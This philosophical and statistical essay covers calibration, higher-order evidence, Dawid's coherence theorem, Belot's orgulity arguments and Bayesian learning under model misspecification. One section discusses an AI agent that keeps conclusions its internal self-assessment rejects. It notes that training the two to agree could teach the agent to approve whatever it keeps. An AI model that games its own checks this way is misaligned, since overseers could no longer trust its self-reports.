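In the example, *n* is 0.95 and *z* is 0.70. The rule can also raise confidence. Someone who is 60 percent sure and learns that people in that position are right 80 percent of the time should become 80 percent sure.

Roush defends the rule with the Principal Principle, which requires people to match their confidence in a claim to their estimate of its objective probability. The rule conflicts with the idea that rational agents always stand by their current probabilities. Dawid had argued that this kind of recalibration is incoherent, and Roush avoids a contradiction only by not requiring agents to know their own degrees of belief perfectly. In *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, Briggs (2009) accepts that agents who distrust their own future probabilities may be open to a series of bets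 that loses money whatever happens, but counts this as a sign of self-doubt, not incoherence.

Once the witness has moved to 70 percent, Roush argues, any further correction should be based on the record of witnesses who began at 95 percent and then corrected themselves to 70, not on the record of everyone who is 70 percent sure. Even if researchers had tested 2,000 witnesses who were 95 percent sure, perhaps only 40 would have made that correction, and hardly any would have made a second one. The witness should therefore stop when the data run out, rather than correct herself indefinitely. Roush suspects this often happens after a single step.

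It is sensible to stop there, but running out of data doesn't make the last figure correct. The rule also depends on having a good estimate of one's reliability. The insurer's actuaries have in effect predicted 50 times, with full confidence, that the missing mechanism would not ruin the firm, and they have been right every time. If they estimate their reliability from that record alone, they get 100 percent, and Roush's rule leaves their confidence unchanged.

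### When to resist a warning

Christensen and Lasonen-Aarnio both assume that someone like Aisha can't tell an accurate warning from a misleading one. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) argues that some artificial agents might be able to tell them apart well enough to matter.

In Agolli's main example, an AI agent examines a widely used software library and concludes, by sound reasoning, that attackers could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The evaluator finds no particular error, and this time the warning is wrong. The agent accepts the warning when assessing its own reasoning but still believes that the vulnerability exists, so it is akratic.

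A designer could prevent this with a veto, a rule that withdraws any conclusion the self-assessment rejects. Agolli thinks the best argument for a veto is that it works well as a policy. Suppose the agent receives 1,000 warnings that its reasoning is defective, of which 900 are accurate. It gains a point for keeping a conclusion that came from sound reasoning and loses a point for keeping one that came from defective reasoning. Withdrawing every conclusion scores 0, while keeping them all scores 100 − 900 = −800.

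This argument depends on a premise Agolli calls No Discrimination, which says that the agent cannot separate accurate warnings from misleading ones well enough to do better than always withdrawing its conclusion. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks the agent cannot do this because it would have to be sensitive to an error it had failed to detect. A climber, for example, can't arrange to double-check her equipment only on the days when she has made a mistake. Agolli replies that in an artificial agent, the process that keeps or drops conclusions may use an internal signal that the self-assessment cannot access. Research on language models makes this plausible, but as Agolli acknowledges, no study has yet shown it in the form this reply needs.

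Suppose the signal is present in 95 of the 100 sound cases and 45 of the 900 defective ones. No Discrimination is then false of an agent that keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present. This agent keeps 140 conclusions and scores 95 − 45 = 50, more than it would score by always withdrawing.

Agolli then adds some separate evidence to the self-assessment, such as a fallible check of the disputed reasoning. The 1,000 warned cases divide as follows.

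| Internal signal | Result of check | Sound reasoning | Defective reasoning | Agent | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Present | Not favourable | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 | Drops | Approves |
| Absent | Not favourable | 3 | 836 | Drops | Rejects |

A self-assessment can be right in most cases overall but wrong in most of the cases where it disagrees with the agent. Here it is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases, but a veto makes a difference only in the 101 cases where the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those. The agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, and the signal is far more common when the reasoning was sound, so these disagreements include many of the self-assessment's mistakes. Adding a veto lowers the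 score from 50 to 37.

The self-assessment can still help the agent decide which conclusions to verify. Suppose verifying a conclusion before reporting it subtracts 0.2 points from the agent's score. Verifying the 101 disputed conclusions would raise their score from 13 to 36.8, while verifying the 39 approved ones would lower theirs from 37 to 30.2. The agent therefore does best to report the approved conclusions without verification and to verify the disputed ones instead of discarding them.

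In a contrasting example, an auditing agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger are not unique. Its self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it anyway. Letting the self-assessment veto conclusions would fix this agent but make the agent with the useful signal worse. Both agents keep a conclusion that their self-assessment rejects, so the conflict alone doesn't show whether the conclusion or the self-assessment is mistaken. Training an agent to make the two agree doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could learn to approve whatever conclusions it keeps.

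Agolli therefore proposes a constraint called Comparative Authority. When an agent's self-assessment rejects a conclusion, the agent should scrutinise that conclusion, but not automatically withdraw it. Designers should let the self-assessment force withdrawals only if they have evidence that this makes the agent better at separating sound from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. They should also let reliable information correct the self-assessment, without making the self-assessment simply repeat the agent's conclusions.

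Agolli chose the numbers to show that such a case is possible, and the result depends on the penalty for keeping a defective conclusion. If that lost three points instead of one, following the signal would score 95 − 135 = −40, and withdrawing everything would again be better. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, the agent would need a much better signal to justify resisting a warning. Agolli partly allows for this by giving the self-assessment more authority over what an agent does than over what it believes. Even an agent that is right to keep its conclusion may have good reason to postpone an irreversible action. Similarly, Aisha could descend and redo the calculation before committing to the crossing.

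### Failures that give no warning

All these proposals cover how an agent should respond after receiving a warning. Each of the 1,000 cases in Agolli's example includes a warning, and Aisha gets hers because she happens to notice her altitude. A hypoxic pilot who miscalculates and never looks at the altimeter has reasoned badly, but these theories would not help her notice her mistake. Her symptoms might not help much either. *Hypoxia-Like Events in Aircraft* (Connolly, 2021) reports that symptoms during flight are often mild, nonspecific and transient.

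The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Christensen and Katia Vavova distinguish two versions of Independence. Under the stricter version, which applies even without a warning, agents must revise a belief to the extent that they lack good independent reason to trust the reasoning behind it. The insurer would have to revise its beliefs, but so would almost everyone else, since people who set aside all their perception or all their reasoning have nothing left to support it with. Christensen and Vavova argue that this version leads to skepticism. Under the milder version, agents revise only to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. This avoids skepticism, but it gives the insurer no reason to change anything during its 50 quiet years.

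The insurer's actuaries could still get a warning from outside the firm. If they learned that about 40 of 100 similar firms with equally clean records had gone bankrupt over 50 years, that would be higher-order evidence about their own methods. They could raise their estimate of the yearly chance of ruin by about one percentage point without knowing the mechanism. But they would need enough similar firms, and enough bankruptcies among them, to estimate the rate.

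## Proofs that a coherent forecaster must expect to succeed

Dawid proved in 1982 that coherent forecasters must be certain that their forecasts will be calibrated in the long run, however little they know about their subject. Suppose the insurer's actuaries learn about the bankruptcies at similar firms and revise their forecasts. If they are coherent, they can't suspect that the revised forecasts will be miscalibrated in the long run.

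In Dawid's example, a weather forecaster states each day the probability of rain the next day, using everything observed so far. A critic tests the forecaster on a selection of days. The critic may pick every day, only Mondays, only days after rain, or only days with a forecast close to 30 percent, but must make each choice before seeing that day's weather. Otherwise the critic could pick only dry days and make almost any forecaster look bad.

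The theorem needs some notation:

- Π is the forecaster's probability distribution over all possible histories.
- *Yᵢ* is 1 if it rains on day *i* and 0 if it doesn't.
- *Ŷᵢ* is the forecast for day *i*, which is the probability of rain under Π given everything known the day before.
- *ξᵢ* is 1 if the critic includes day *i* and 0 otherwise.
- *νₖ* is the number of days included up to day *k*, *pₖ* is the share of them on which it rained, and *πₖ* is the average forecast for them.

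Dawid's theorem is that, with probability one under Π,

if *νₖ* → ∞, then *pₖ* − *πₖ* → 0.

The forecaster assigns probability one to the claim that, as any test set keeps growing, the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency will shrink to zero. For example, if the critic picks the days with forecasts close to 30 percent, the forecaster is certain that it will rain on about 30 percent of them.

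The proof treats the forecaster's errors as a gambler's winnings in a fair game:

1. The error on day *i* is *Yᵢ* − *Ŷᵢ*. The forecast is the forecaster's own expectation of *Yᵢ*, so under Π the expected error is zero whatever has happened before. Picking days without looking ahead doesn't change this.
2. Divide the error on the *n*th included day by *n* and keep a running total. Its expected value tomorrow always equals its value today. Mathematicians call such a sequence a martingale.
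3. The expected square of each error is at most 1/4. The expected square of the total therefore never exceeds ¼ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which is about 0.41.
4. By a standard theorem, a martingale with a bound like this settles down to a finite value with probability one.
5. If the total settles down, the plain average of the errors must shrink to zero. An average error stuck at 0.1, for example, would make the total grow roughly like 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which has no limit. The average error is *pₖ* − *πₖ*, so the gap closes.

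Every probability in the proof comes from Π, and the proof doesn't use the actual weather. The theorem applies equally to a forecaster who understands the atmosphere and to one who made everything up, as long as both are coherent. Since good and bad forecasters are equally certain of being calibrated, their certainty is no evidence that they are.

### Why a bad record changes nothing

Dawid shows how odd this is with an example about temperature. Each day the forecaster states a median for tomorrow's maximum, a value that the temperature is as likely to exceed as not. The median takes into account everything known so far, so to the forecaster the chance of exceeding it is one half whatever happened on earlier days, as with tosses of a fair coin.

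Suppose the temperature exceeds the forecaster's median on 80 of the first 100 days. According to the forecaster's own probabilities, the chance of 80 or more was less than one in a billion. But the forecaster must still give tomorrow's temperature an even chance of exceeding tomorrow's median.

Coherent forecasters can learn from their mistakes. If Π gives some probability to an unusually hot year, a run of hot days will raise both that probability and the next median. But the forecaster can't doubt the median that results from this learning.

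For the same reason, Dawid concludes that recalibrating sequential forecasts is incoherent. Suppose it has rained on only 20 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast. A forecaster who next arrives at 30 percent and changes it to 20 gives one event two probabilities on the same information, because the forecaster already knew about the earlier misses when arriving at 30. But someone who estimates several quantities before learning any of the answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, can coherently treat the errors as related, because the same person made all the estimates.

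The theorem also conflicts with Cromwell's rule, a principle that many Bayesians accept. In its simple form, the rule forbids giving probability zero to anything that could happen. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that they might be mistaken. Dawid prefers a weaker form that makes an exception for events nobody needs to worry about, such as a dart hitting one exact point on a board. That exception doesn't cover miscalibration, which is common in practice, yet a coherent forecaster must give it probability zero.

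Dawid wrote that this result had shaken his confidence that the theory of coherence applies everywhere. He suggested that forecasters treat their own probabilities as tentatively as they would treat forecasting software, and change or replace them if their record is bad enough. This amounts to checking a model against outside data. He admitted that doing so is incoherent and that nothing guarantees better forecasts.

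In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but was not alarmed by it. He wrote that coherence is a very mild requirement. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, although Kadane would expect that person to be proved wrong within days. He also pointed out that to write down Π, the forecaster would have to list every future event that might affect a forecast, including new meteorological theories and their dates of publication, and decide in advance how to respond to each. No human being could do this, but someone who had done it could reasonably expect to learn, in the end, everything there is to know about tomorrow's rain. That person would also have no obvious reason to change course after a bad record, having already decided how to respond to it.

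Kadane's defence is a good one for an ideal forecaster. Real forecasters have not considered every possibility, so a long run of misses may show them that they left something out. The defence therefore gives them no reason to be certain of their own calibration.

### When the certainty is false

Dawid also describes a condition under which the forecaster's certainty is justified. If the forecaster's model includes the true process, and the forecaster has spread probability over all the processes in the model, then under weak technical conditions the forecasts will be calibrated. Otherwise, they may be miscalibrated.

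A forecaster might think that each day has the same unknown chance of rain, independent of the other days, and start by considering every value of that chance equally likely. After *r* rainy days out of *n*, the forecast is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is Carnap's method with λ = 2, which gave the actuaries their 1.9 percent. The forecaster assigns probability one to its forecasts matching the frequency of rain in the long run, both over all days and over the days that follow rain. If each day in fact has an 80 percent chance of repeating the previous day's weather, it rains on half the days over time and the forecast settles near 50 percent. The forecasts then match the frequency over all days, but they are far too low for days after rain, because it rains on 80 percent of those.

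A better model would fix this particular problem. Dawid wondered whether some coherent forecaster might be safe from every such failure, so that its certainty of success would always be correct. He thought this doubtful but not impossible. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that any forecaster would fail in some possible weather, because the chance of rain could differ from every forecast. For example, it could be 80 percent on every day with a 30 percent forecast.

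Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, presents a version without chance, which he credits to Oakes and Dawid. An adversary makes it snow on every day when the forecast probability of snow is below one half, and on no day when it is one half or more. At least one of these two groups of days grows forever, and in that group the average forecast always differs from the actual frequency of snow by at least 50 percentage points.

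If the forecaster uses (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2), with *r* now counting snowy days, the adversary's strategy makes it snow every second day, and the forecasts run 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. The forecaster misses this obvious pattern because its model ignores the order of the days. A forecaster who considered alternating weather would learn the pattern quickly, and the adversary would have to produce a different sequence.

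Choosing forecasts at random doesn't help forecasters if the adversary sees each day's forecast before choosing the weather. Belot notes that forecasters can win some variants of the game, which Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, among others, have studied.

### How common the failures are

In 1985 the statistician Mark Schervish argued that failure is as normal as success, because uncountably many weather sequences like the adversary's defeat any given forecaster, and uncountably many defeat every computable forecaster at once. Dawid answered that these sequences must still be rare in some sense, because every computable Bayesian forecaster gives them a combined probability of zero. But the dispute is about whether forecasters are right to give them probability zero.

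Belot wanted a measure of rarity that doesn't depend on anyone's probabilities, so he took one from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies closeness and limits. We can explain it with a game in which two players write an infinite weather record together. Player 1 writes a finite run of snowy and snowless days, Player 2 adds another, and they take turns forever. Player 1 wins if the resulting record belongs to a set agreed in advance; otherwise Player 2 wins. If Player 2 has a strategy that always wins, mathematicians call the set meagre and regard it as negligibly small. A property is typical if the records without it form a meagre set.

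For example, suppose the set consists of the records in which snow eventually stops for good. Player 2 wins by adding one snowy day at every turn. So the set is meagre, and a typical record has infinitely many snowy days.

Now let the set contain the records on which a given forecaster is calibrated. On each turn, Player 2 copies the adversary until the average error, on days with low forecasts or on days with high ones, reaches 25 percentage points. Player 1 can't prevent this, even by first writing 1,000 days on which the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, with low forecasts on half of them. Each day Player 2 adds has an error of at least 50 points, so 500 more days of either kind bring the average error for that kind to at least 25 points, and Player 2 needs fewer than 1,000 days to get them. Player 2 can do the same on every later turn, so the error never settles to zero. Every forecaster,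 coherent or not, is therefore miscalibrated on typical records, even though coherent forecasters are certain that they will be calibrated.

A companion paper, *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013), extends the complaint from calibration to learning in general ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). Its target is a family of theorems about convergence to the truth, which imply that if an infinite stream of observations would settle a question, a Bayesian agent must be certain that its probability for the right answer will approach one. Bayesians have relied on such theorems to answer the charge that their probabilities are merely subjective. The statistician Leonard Savage understood objectivity as the agreement that investigators can expect to reach when they share enough evidence, according to *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, 2018).

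Suppose an engineer records each day whether a machine had a fault and wants to know whether the faults will ever stop for good. No finite record can settle this. Belot calls the engineer open-minded if, whatever she has seen, some further run of days would leave her probability that the faults will stop at one half or more, and some other run would leave it below one half. An adversary can then hold back faults until she thinks they will probably stop, send faults until she thinks they probably won't, and repeat this forever. The faults never stop, but her probability keeps crossing one half and never settles on the right answer. Belot proved that any open-minded agent fails in this way on typical records, and that the agent must assign probability zero to the set of records on which it fails.

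He accepts that Bayesians fail on typical records, as any open-minded method does. He objects that a sensible engineer might pick the best method she can find and still think there is some chance that it will fail, yet Bayesians must call this combination of attitudes incoherent. Their theory, he writes, makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory". A Bayesian can't avoid failure by adjusting her probabilities, because if she alters them to succeed on some of the records where they failed, they will fail on infinitely many others.

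Belot considers two ways to avoid this problem. One is to dismiss the bad records as skeptical fantasies, like the idea that life is a dream. He answers that each record is an observable course of events, and that the data would eventually rule it out if it were false. The other is to forbid open-mindedness about such questions. He finds this strange, because an astronomer who wonders whether a moon's tumbling is chaotic or follows a very complicated cycle has no reason to think some finite set of observations must settle the question permanently. A ban also wouldn't help with calibration, where every forecaster fails on typical records.

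A similar problem arises in ordinary statistics. For a coin of unknown bias, any agent who gives some probability to every range of biases will almost certainly converge to the true one. In the 1960s, the statistician David Freedman proved that this kind of spread isn't enough when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, as with an insurer's yearly number of claims, which has no fixed upper limit. Data from the true hypothesis can then make an agent who had not ruled it out nearly certain of a false one. In the topological sense, most ways of spreading probability over all the hypotheses fail for most of them, although statisticians know some that always work. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) proved in *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency* that an agent can fail to converge to the true hypothesis even when a computer could calculate both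 that hypothesis and the agent's starting probabilities.

### Whether topology should matter

The obvious weak point in Belot's argument is the step from "typical" to "worth taking seriously". Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that topology is a theory of closeness and limits, while probability is a theory of rational belief, and that a set that is small in the topological sense need not be small in the probabilistic sense, or vice versa.

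A fair coin illustrates this. Almost everyone is certain that the share of heads will approach one half, and the probability that it does is one. But the set of records in which it does is meagre, since on every turn Player 2 can write heads until the share exceeds 90 percent. Someone who expected typical records would expect a fair coin's share of heads never to settle. Belot himself suggested this example to Nielsen and Stewart, who discuss it in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019).

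Nielsen and Stewart use the coin example to show which version of Belot's argument is worth defending. Cisewski and colleagues had taken Belot to mean that rational agents must never give probability one to a meagre set, which would make ordinary beliefs about coins irrational. Nielsen and Stewart read Belot as claiming only that an agent should sometimes be allowed to give its own failure a positive probability when failure is typical. This claim is much more plausible, and the coin example doesn't refute it. Defending it still requires a reason to give typical failures any probability, and Nielsen and Stewart agree that nobody has properly explained when confidence should depend on topology.

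Huttegger also questions open-mindedness. Being open-minded in Belot's sense about some questions means being closed-minded about others, and such closed-mindedness is often reasonable. For example, someone might be sure that a coin's chance of heads is a fraction such as 1/3 or 7/10, while allowing that the coin could have two heads or two tails. After seeing one head and one tail, that person should be certain that the tosses will never become all heads or all tails.

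Huttegger's main reply is that the exceptional records don't matter to agents who only have finite data. Suppose an agent gives every finite record a probability above zero. Then for any record on which learning succeeds, there is another that is identical for as many days as one likes but on which learning fails, and vice versa. The agent can therefore never tell from its observations which kind of record it faces. For this reason Huttegger adopts a framework from the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, which treats two events as the same if they differ only by a set of probability zero. Since the exceptional records have probability zero, learning succeeds without exception in this framework.

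This solution seems too easy. Records in which the faults stop and records in which they continue can also match for any finite length, yet the framework distinguishes them if the agent gives both a positive probability. The failures are removed by the agent's own judgment that they have probability zero, which is the judgment Belot objects to. Huttegger's point about finite data is stronger without the framework, because it raises the question of whether anything in this dispute could affect what an agent does.

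### Giving up countable additivity

Other replies accept Belot's demand for modesty and change the rules of probability to allow it. According to *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), agents can meet this demand by using imprecise probabilities instead of single numbers, or by rejecting the rule of countable additivity.

The ordinary addition rule for probabilities covers finite lists of exclusive possibilities, and countable additivity extends it to countably infinite lists. The probabilist Bruno de Finetti opposed the extension, and his best-known example is a lottery with one ticket for every whole number. If every ticket has the same positive chance of winning, the chances add up to infinity. If every ticket has zero chance, the extended rule makes the total zero, although some ticket must win. So an agent who accepts the extended rule can't consider the lottery fair, and de Finetti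 thought an agent should be allowed to.

The convergence theorems also depend on the extended rule. Elga (2016) argues in *Bayesian Humility* that without it, a Bayesian can be as doubtful as they like about ever reaching the truth. Nielsen and Stewart proved that if coherence requires only the ordinary addition rule, there are uncountably many coherent agents who give a positive probability to each of their typical failures.

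But this modesty does very little. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens to such agents when data arrive. A record of 0s and 1s is called chaotic if the share of 1s swings forever between nearly 0 and nearly 100 percent. One of Nielsen and Stewart's modest agents might begin with a 50 percent probability that the record will be chaotic. As soon as the data depart from one special sequence, which they almost always would, that probability drops to zero and stays there, whether or not the record is chaotic. In Elga's example, as Gong and colleagues describe it, the agent is sure at the start that it will end up certain of a falsehood. That certainty then feels no different to the agent from certainty about a truth, and the agent acts on it in the same way.

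Gong and colleagues conclude that such agents aren't modest in any ordinary sense, because the chance of failure they admit never affects their decisions. Nielsen and Stewart construct another kind of agent, which keeps its doubt, but only by being certain from the start that the record is chaotic and never changing its mind. These constructions answer Belot, who asked only that Bayesians be allowed to give their own failure some probability. But an agent worried about a catastrophe would want its doubt to make it more careful, and these agents' doubt doesn't have that effect.

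### Which questions are affected

In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando (2024) keeps the rules of probability unchanged and asks how widespread the problem is. She assumes that the agent gives every finite record a nonzero probability, and she sorts questions by how data could answer them.

The agent always reaches the truth about a question that a finite amount of data is sure to settle, such as whether the first 100 patients in a trial recovered. It reaches the truth on typical records when data could verify a claim but might never refute it, as with the claim that a machine will eventually have a fault. It also does so for claims that data could refute but never verify, and for some harder questions.

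For any agent whose probabilities a computer could calculate, Zaffora Blando identifies a question on which failure is typical. The question is roughly whether the record will pass every computable statistical test for being a random product of the agent's own probabilities. The agent is certain from the start that it will, and no data can change that certainty, but typical records fail at least one test. So whether their own model fits the world is one of the questions on which Bayesian agents are overconfident by Belot's standard.

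The insurer's urgent question is whether a ruinous year will ever come. This is one of the easier kinds of question, but the insurer is still at risk. Actuaries who give a ruinous year no chance don't meet Zaffora Blando's condition, because they have ruled out some finite records. Actuaries who do meet it will learn the truth from a ruinous year, but too late to save the firm.

### From infinite records to finite ones

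No finite record contradicts a claim about the infinite long run, as Kadane pointed out. Nielsen and Stewart proved that for any ordinary Bayesian forecaster, there is another agent who gives the same probability to every finite record but gives probability one to everything that is topologically typical. Combined with Belot's result about calibration, this means that two forecasters could announce identical forecasts every day forever while one is certain of being calibrated and the other is certain of being miscalibrated. Neither their forecasts nor any bet that a finite record could settle would reveal the difference. The infinite form of the arrogance that Belot objects to therefore can't explain why a real agent walks into a disaster.

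But Dawid's argument also has a finite version, which follows from the first step of his proof and a standard inequality. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the errors on *n* test days have an average of zero, don't correlate with one another, and each have a variance of at most 1/4. The probability that the average forecast misses the observed frequency by *ε* or more is therefore at most

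1/(4*nε*²).

With 1,000 test days, a coherent forecaster can assign a probability of at most 2.5 percent to being off by 10 percentage points or more. The proof uses only the ordinary addition rule, so the bound holds without countable additivity and doesn't depend on topology. It applies even to the forecaster whose model ignored the tendency of wet days to follow wet days, though that forecaster will be off by about 30 points on days after rain.

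With 50 test days, the limit rises to 50 percent, so coherence doesn't force the insurer's actuaries to be very confident about 50 yearly forecasts. If they are certain that the missing mechanism won't ruin the firm, it is because their model assigns that outcome zero probability, and they could drop that assumption and remain coherent. The theorems show that coherence won't lead a forecaster to doubt a bad model, but not that coherent forecasters usually have bad models or how often a bad model ends in ruin.

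An auditor who can't wait for outcomes might still find errors by checking whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with each other. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, October 2026) works out how much such a check can prove. The forecasters are computer programs, including language models, that answer related questions one at a time. One commercial program gave three mutually exclusive labels probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average. These can't all be calibrated, because the true frequencies add up to at most one. Kato tested four programs on two datasets, and in all seven combinations that reached the final stage, the answers alone proved some miscalibration. The proven minimum for the average error ranged from 0.029 to 0.194.

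Incoherent answers can still be calibrated. Suppose a program always answers correctly, with 0 or 100 percent, when asked whether an event will happen, but always says 50 percent when asked whether it won't. If such events happen half the time, both sets of answers match the frequencies, although the two answers about each event add up to 50 or 150 percent instead of 100.

The reverse case, in which a forecaster passes the check but is wrong, matters more for the insurer. A forecaster whose answers always fit together passes every check of this kind, however far the answers are from the truth, because neither the answers nor the logical relations between the questions reveal an error in a coherent belief. Kato therefore reads a result of zero as "not refuted", never as "calibrated". The three actuaries who put next year's chance of ruin at 0, 1.9 and 50 percent, and the chance of no ruin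 at 100, 98.1 and 50 percent, would all get zero, because each actuary's two answers add up to 100 percent.

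## Learning when the truth is not among the hypotheses

Even if an agent's answers all fit together, how far new evidence can correct its beliefs depends on which hypotheses it considers. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, analyzed the case where the true hypothesis isn't among them. Under certain assumptions, conditioning on more evidence makes the agent increasingly certain of whichever false hypothesis is closest to the truth.

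Suppose an agent is studying a fair coin but considers only two possibilities, a 60 percent chance of heads and an 80 percent chance. It starts with even odds between them. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60 percent by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.2, or 2. A head and a tail together multiply the odds by 1.5. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds are 1.5^50, or about 640 million to one, in favour of 60 percent. The agent has applied Bayes' rule correctly and become almost certain that a fair coin has a 60 percent chance of landing heads.

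"Closest" here refers to Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a hypothesis predicts the data that a true process produces. If *q*(*y*) is the true probability of an outcome *y*, and *p*(*y*) is the probability under the hypothesis, the divergence is

KL(*q*‖*p*) = Σ *q*(*y*) log [*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)],

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. It is zero if the hypothesis gets every probability right, positive otherwise, and infinite if the hypothesis rules out something that can happen. For the fair coin, using natural logarithms, the 60 percent hypothesis has a divergence of ½ log(0.5/0.6) + ½ log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.0204. The 80 percent hypothesis has a divergence of about 0.2231.

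Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, sketch a proof of Berk's result that applies easily to the coin:

1. Each toss multiplies the odds by some factor, so it adds a term to the logarithm of the odds.
2. By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms approaches the difference between the two divergences, which is 0.2027.
3. After *n* tosses, the odds have therefore grown by a factor of roughly e^(0.2027*n*). For 100 tosses, this again gives about 640 million.

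The starting odds hardly matter. An agent that initially considered the 80 percent hypothesis a million times more likely than the 60 percent one would still favour 60 percent by about 640 to one after the same 100 tosses. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) makes the general point that an agent's starting probabilities matter less as data accumulate, but more data usually can't undo the effect of a wrong model.

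The closest hypothesis predicts best on average, but it may be badly wrong about the outcomes that matter most. Suppose the home insurer's actuaries are choosing between two models. The first has the right bell-shaped distribution for ordinary claims but puts the yearly chance of ruin at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, which gives it a divergence of about 0.036. The second has the right chance of ruin but overstates average claims by a third of a standard deviation, which gives it a divergence of about 0.055. If the actuaries conditioned on the pooled records of thousands of similar firms, they would become nearly certain of the first model, even though it understates the chance of ruin by a factor of 100.

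When two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the agent may never settle on either. Esponda and Pouzo show this with a fair coin and an agent that allows only a 25 or a 75 percent chance of heads. Each head triples the odds in favour of 75 percent and each tail divides them by three. In 100 tosses, there is more than a one in three chance that the numbers of heads and tails will differ by at least ten, which would leave the agent at least 59,000 to one in favour of one hypothesis. As the tosses continue, it never stops swinging between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

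### Testing every hypothesis at once

Conditioning compares the hypotheses with one another, so it can't show that all of them are bad. To find that out, the agent has to compare each hypothesis with the data directly.

If the coin had a 60 percent chance of heads, the agent should expect 60 heads in 100 tosses, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. The actual count of 50 is about two standard deviations away, and such a coin would miss by that much only about 5 percent of the time. The 80 percent hypothesis misses by 7.5 standard deviations. More tosses at the same rate of heads make the agent more confident in the 60 percent hypothesis while also strengthening the evidence against it. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the 60 percent hypothesis misses by about 6.5 standard deviations, but the odds favouring it over the 80 percent hypothesis have reached about 10^88 to one.

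Statisticians call this kind of comparison model checking. George Box argued in 1980 that statisticians need both to estimate quantities within a model, by conditioning on the data, and to criticise the model, by asking whether the data would be surprising if it were true. Gelman and Shalizi defend a similar practice, in which they fit a model, use it to simulate new data sets, and see whether the real data look like the simulated ones. The plots that exposed the fault in the model of American voters were a check of this kind.

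A model check can reject every hypothesis without supplying a better one. It also requires the agent to go beyond conditioning. An agent that only conditions has to attribute the missing heads to bad luck, because it gave every other bias a probability of zero. Similarly, Dawid's coherent forecaster must keep trusting its next forecast after a run of bad ones.

Someone must also choose what to check. A record of 60 heads followed by 40 tails matches the 60 percent hypothesis exactly if the agent only counts heads, but anyone who looked at the order would conclude that the tosses were not independent. A statistician who checked only average claims would find nothing wrong with the insurance model that understates ruin. Counting ruined firms would expose the error, because the model predicts about one ruin in 10,000 firm-years and about 100 would occur.

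Checking everything isn't a solution either, because more checks mean more false alarms. If an agent runs 20 independent checks and rejects a model whenever a result is in the most surprising 5 percent, it has a 64 percent chance of rejecting a model that is exactly right. Jewson describes a related practice called sensitivity analysis, in which statisticians repeat a study with somewhat different models to see whether the conclusions change. The informal version also depends on which alternatives they think of.

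An agent may also get a warning from the learning process itself. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) examines a different updating rule, under which an agent can end up with a stable blend of hypotheses. With the 25 and 75 percent hypotheses and a fair coin, the agent would end up giving about half its belief to each, and so assign heads the correct probability. If its model had been right, it would have become certain of one hypothesis, so its failure to do so shows that the model is wrong. But this test can miss errors. No blend of 60 and 80 percent is closer to 50 percent than 60 percent alone, so the agent in the original example would probably settle on 60 percent and get no warning.

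### When a longer list makes learning worse

When the truth is not among an agent's hypotheses, considering more hypotheses can make Bayesian learning worse, even if one of the hypotheses is good enough for the task. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found such a case in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*.

In the simplest experiment, the computer tosses a fair coin to produce each data point. On heads, it picks a random horizontal position between −1 and 1 and sets the height to zero plus random noise. On tails, it puts the point at exactly (0, 0). The best prediction of the height is therefore always zero. The agent considers a flat line and increasingly wiggly curves, up to polynomials of degree 50, but it wrongly assumes that the noise has the same size everywhere, when half the points have none.

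The list of hypotheses includes the flat line at zero, which is correct, gives the best predictions and has the smallest divergence. Yet after 100 points, the agent's average curve wiggled noticeably around zero. The points lying exactly on the correct line caused this. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed them, ordinary Bayesian learning worked well.

The main experiments used up to 50 or 100 possible predictors, of which only four mattered, and again made half the points exact. With 50 predictors, the agent's squared error over the first 100 points averaged about three times that of the best hypothesis. The agent was also overconfident, in that its errors were larger than it expected. It eventually recovered, but took much longer with 100 predictors than with 50. When the model was correct, adding predictors did almost no harm.

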